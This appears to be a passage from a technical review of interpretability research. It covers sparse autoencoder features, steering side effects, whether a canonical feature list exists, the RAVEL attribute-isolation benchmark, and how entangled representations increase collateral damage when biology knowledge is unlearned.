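Probes had the highest MCC, usually by a wide margin, as expected of a method that uses labels. Their scores and SpADE's held steady up to a correlation of 0.5 and then declined, and the probes lost their lead at about 0.9. Sparse shift autoencoders held steady up to 1, as the theory behind them predicts. They and Top-K were among the best unsupervised methods. The autoencoders trained on natural text did about as well as the best ones trained on the grammar's sentences. Controlled data may therefore be unnecessary for finding features, though the researchers needed it to test them.

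The DCI-ES scores showed that low completeness kept MCC below 1. Disentanglement (D), informativeness and explicitness were high for every kind of autoencoder. Most features therefore responded to one concept, but each concept was spread over many features. When probes were limited to a set number of features, their performance generally levelled off at about ten, but with ReLU autoencoders it was still rising at 50.

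The codes were therefore modular and explicit but not compact. Their D may be high partly because they had many more dimensions than there were concepts.

### Separate features without separate control

*Steering* means changing a feature while the model runs to see how its output changes. Mueller and colleagues took the feature that correlated best with a concept and set it to five times its highest value in the training data. They then used a probe on the model's last layer to measure how much the log-odds of every concept changed. Because D was high and completeness low, they expected that if steering failed, it would be by affecting the intended concept too weakly rather than by affecting other concepts.

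Steering did increase the intended concept, but it often moved several others too. The *selectivity* of a feature is the size of the change in its own concept divided by the sum of the changes in the values of all other concepts. The table shows the average over features, with the best feature in brackets:

| Autoencoder | Correlation in training | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.1 | 0.29 (0.38) | 0.25 (0.36) |
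| ReLU | 0.9 | 0.31 (0.41) | 0.29 (0.52) |
| Top-K | 0.1 | 0.84 (1.01) | 0.45 (0.60) |
| Top-K | 0.9 | 0.53 (0.76) | 0.67 (0.85) |
| Sparse shift | 0.1 | 0.29 (0.50) | 0.37 (0.80) |
| Sparse shift | 0.9 | 0.50 (1.29) | 0.36 (0.83) |

A selectivity of 0.5 means that the unintended changes add up to twice the intended one. The sum covers seven to nine other values. With eight, each unintended change would average a quarter of the intended one, which is still far from separate control. Raising the correlation in the training data did not consistently lower selectivity, so this correlation cannot be the main cause of low selectivity.

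Mueller and colleagues tested whether the features interfere with each other inside the model. They steered two features separately, added the effects, and compared the sum with the effect of steering both at once. The two agreed closely, with an R² of at least 0.98 in every case. This is unsurprising for sparse shift autoencoders, because they work on the same last layer as the probe, where effects on a linear probe add up. The result is informative for the other autoencoders because they worked on a middle layer.

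A small example shows how features can avoid interacting and still lack separate control. Suppose f₁ follows only science and f₂ only positive sentiment, so D is 1, and that the rest of the model computes

science in the output = 3f₁ + f₂

positive sentiment in the output = f₁ + 3f₂

Raising f₁ by 1 increases science by 3 and positive sentiment by 1, while raising f₂ by 1 increases science by 1 and positive sentiment by 3. Raising both features by 1 increases each output by 4, which is exactly the sum of the separate effects, even though neither feature controls only one concept.

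Scores such as MCC and D measure how the concepts in a text relate to the features. Steering depends on how the features affect the output, which these scores don't measure. In a VAE, the encoder and decoder are trained together, so there is some reason to expect the two relationships to match. A sparse autoencoder is attached to an already trained model, whose later layers never learned to use the autoencoder's features one at a time. Mueller and colleagues also cite earlier evidence that the features that detect a concept in the input are mostly different from those that control it in the output. But when they chose features by their estimated effect on the output, steering became stronger and slightly less selective.

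The experiment used extreme steering, at five times the highest observed value, and gentler steering might be more selective. The grammar covers only four concepts with discrete values, and its sentences are much less varied than ordinary text. Mueller and colleagues accepted this lack of variety to get perfect labels for several concepts in every sentence. Without those labels, they could not have told whether steering a feature for science also changed sentiment.

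Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, studied more varied behaviour, using their own list of 67 behaviours. They steered three language models along a direction for each behaviour, which they found by comparing prompts that encourage the behaviour with prompts that suppress it. Another model rated every answer for all 67 behaviours. In between 33% and 50% of the pairs they tested, steering one behaviour significantly changed the other.

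Many of the links were asymmetric. In one model, steering towards thoroughness made the answers admit uncertainty more often, while steering towards admitting uncertainty made them less thorough. No measure of similarity between two directions can predict this asymmetry, because the similarity is the same in either order. The best measure explained at most 23% of the variation in the links.

Some of this coupling may reflect real dependence between the concepts. In *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026), steering a model along one of two axes of cultural values also shifted it along the other. The two axes correlate at 0.474 across countries in survey data, so the model may have learned a real relationship. As with foot length and height, a real relationship doesn't help a user who wants to change only one of the two.

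### Whether text has a natural list of features

These tests all started from a list of concepts that researchers had chosen. Sparse autoencoders might make this unnecessary if they always found the same list. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) calls a list canonical if it is unique, complete and *atomic*, meaning its entries cannot be broken down further.

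An early reason for doubt was *feature splitting*, in which one feature of a small autoencoder becomes several in a larger one. In a 2023 example, a feature for base64, a way of writing data as text, split into separate features for letters, digits and encoded text. Both versions seem reasonable, just as the circuit could be described by two quantities or by four.

To test whether an autoencoder's list of features was complete, Leask and colleagues inserted single features from a larger autoencoder into a smaller one. If the smaller one then reconstructed the activations better, the feature had added new information. They compared autoencoders with 768 and 1,536 features, trained on the language model GPT-2 Small. In the larger one, 657 features, including one for the phrase "make sure", had no close counterpart in the smaller one. Larger autoencoders continued to add new features, so the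 smaller ones' lists were incomplete.

An autoencoder with a larger list of features can learn features that combine concepts. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. The autoencoder can use six features, one for each colour and shape, and describe a blue square with two of them. If it has nine features, one for each combination, it needs only one active feature per object. The sparsity penalty therefore favours the nine combinations, even though each one entangles a colour with a shape.

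Leask and colleagues found signs of this by training a second autoencoder on the directions of 49,152 features from the first. It broke down a feature for Albert Einstein into components that included scientists, famous people, German, and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of a feature's components, GPT-4o-mini picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. But the components explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so the Einstein feature may also contain something that its components don't capture.

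Barez and colleagues describe two further problems. In *feature absorption*, a general feature stays inactive on inputs that a more specific feature covers. For example, a feature for words that start with S may not activate on "short" because that word has its own feature. The features also depend on the random seed, and often fewer than half recur in a second run with a different seed.

*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) defines an autoencoder as identifiable if separate training runs produce nearly the same features, apart from their order and sign. Like Duan and colleagues' ranking of image models, this test requires no labels, but features can agree across runs without being meaningful. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2024) reports autoencoders that split a single yes-or-no attribute into ten or more features with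 no clear meaning. These features were still more similar across seeds and training sets than chance would predict.

The best evidence for a natural list comes from Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They assume that a model's representations are sparse sums of fixed atomic features. They prove that, under further conditions, a small autoencoder should find the most common features, and larger autoencoders should keep those and add rarer ones. To test this, they trained autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 features on two embedding models, which summarise a whole text in one vector.

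About 70% of the directions in autoencoders with 4,096 features had a close match in every larger autoencoder. Autoencoders trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their directions. For principal component analysis, the median was 1%.

The theory also predicts that features lost through splitting should return in larger autoencoders. The table follows the feature for words starting with "a". It shows the share of words with each two-letter beginning for which the feature was active:

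| Features in the autoencoder | ah | ab | ap | as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

At the middle size, "ab", "ap" and "as" each had their own feature, which also contained part of the general "a". The largest autoencoder had both the general feature and the specific ones. When Peng and colleagues allowed more features to be active at once in the smaller autoencoders, the dip disappeared. Some splitting may therefore come from too strict a limit on active features rather than from the lack of a natural list.

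These results make a stable core of features more plausible, at least for the two embedding models, although about 30% of the directions did not persist. The results do not directly contradict Leask and colleagues, who studied the internal activations of other models. The proof that the atomic list is unique assumes that every combination of features up to a certain size occurs, which resembles the complete grid of a controlled dataset.

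Even if the list exists, its entries are not the kind of factors the strict definition needs. In the largest autoencoder for one of the models, Peng and colleagues found 114,762 pairs of general and specific features, such as food and potatoes, or potatoes and hash browns. A text about hash browns is also about food, so nobody can switch off "food" and leave "hash browns" on. Some concepts also do not fit on a line. Leask and colleagues mention earlier work in which a group of GPT-2 features for the days of the week formed a circle, as the orientations in dSprites do.

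### Testing one attribute against others

A benchmark doesn't need a complete list if it tests only whether a method separates a few named attributes. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) uses facts that language models have learned about cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. For the 3,552 cities, for example, the attributes are country, continent, language, latitude, longitude and time zone.

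Suppose a method claims to have found where a model stores a city's continent. The test has two parts:

1. While the model completes "Paris is in the continent of", replace that part of its activations with the values from a text about Tokyo. The answer should change from Europe to Asia.
2. Make the same replacement while the model completes "People in Paris speak". The answer should still be French.

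The *Cause* score is the success rate on the first part, and the *Iso* score is the success rate on the second, averaged over the other attributes. The overall score is the average of the two. A replacement that changes nothing has a Cause score of 0 and an Iso score of 1, so an overall score of 0.5 doesn't show that a replacement works.

An attribute may occupy a whole subspace, so this tests blocks of dimensions rather than single dimensions. The most successful method in the original comparison, on Llama2-7B, used supervision to search for a subspace meeting both requirements. *MIB* (2025), a later benchmark, includes the country, continent and language of cities and reports that methods can generally separate them. Replacing the whole vector fails because it changes every attribute. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) uses the same supervised method on Llama-3.1-8B to separate a city's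 language from the other five attributes.

These results show that partial separation is possible in models trained on natural text if someone supplies the attributes and the right answers. The results leave open whether the subspace for language also affects an untested attribute, such as a city's cuisine.

The second requirement can also be odd, because using a country feature to change Paris's country to Japan should leave its continent as Europe, even though a city's country determines its continent. This is like moving the pendulum while holding its shadow fixed. Huang and colleagues accept that some attributes may be impossible to separate, and they treat such a finding as information about how the model organises its knowledge.

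### Removing one subject from a model

Sometimes it is enough to separate a model's knowledge into two parts. *Unlearning* means removing chosen knowledge from a trained model while keeping the rest, for example to make the model less useful for dangerous biological work. Researchers had long suspected that unlearning does more damage to the knowledge being kept when the two parts are entangled. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) tested this in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* by varying the degree of entanglement.

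They trained six language models with 254 million parameters each on English Wikipedia. They used topic labels to divide the articles into biology (about 3.7% of the training text), neighbouring subjects such as medicine and chemistry, and everything else. In each layer, they reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 hidden units for biology. During special training steps, biology articles changed only this reserved part. They switched it off for a tenth of the other articles, so the model had to learn to predict that text without it. They used these steps for the last 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of training, with a different percentage for each model.

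Three measures of the distance between the models' representations of articles confirmed that biology moved further from the other subjects as the share of special steps grew. The researchers then applied three unlearning methods to every model and compared the damage to other knowledge at the same level of forgetting:

| Unlearning method | What it does | Damage in the most entangled model, relative to the most separated ones |
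|---|---|---|
| Weighted gradient ascent | Makes predictions of biology text worse while training on other text | About 4 times |
| Weight divergence regularisation | Trains on other text while pushing the parameters away from their old values | About 1.3 times |
| Representation misdirection | Pushes the activations for biology text in random directions | About 4 times |

The evidence is strongest for the first method. For the second, the margins of error overlapped, and the third did little damage to any of the models. Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that the special steps may also have changed properties other than entanglement. But unlike in earlier studies, the data and the unlearning methods were the same for all the models, six in total, so the result is good evidence that entanglement causes some of the damage.

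This kind of separation is much weaker than the strict definition. It doesn't require a list of the factors behind Wikipedia, and the part of the model that handles biology may mix genetics with botany. Because the purpose is to remove biology, the division that matters is between biology and everything else, and labels for whole articles are enough to train and test this separation.

The boundary between subjects is still unclear. Articles on medicine contain biology that their labels do not record, and unlearning harmed performance on such neighbouring subjects more than on the rest. Someone who wants a model to forget biology but remain useful to doctors has to decide whether a fact about viruses counts as biology or medicine.
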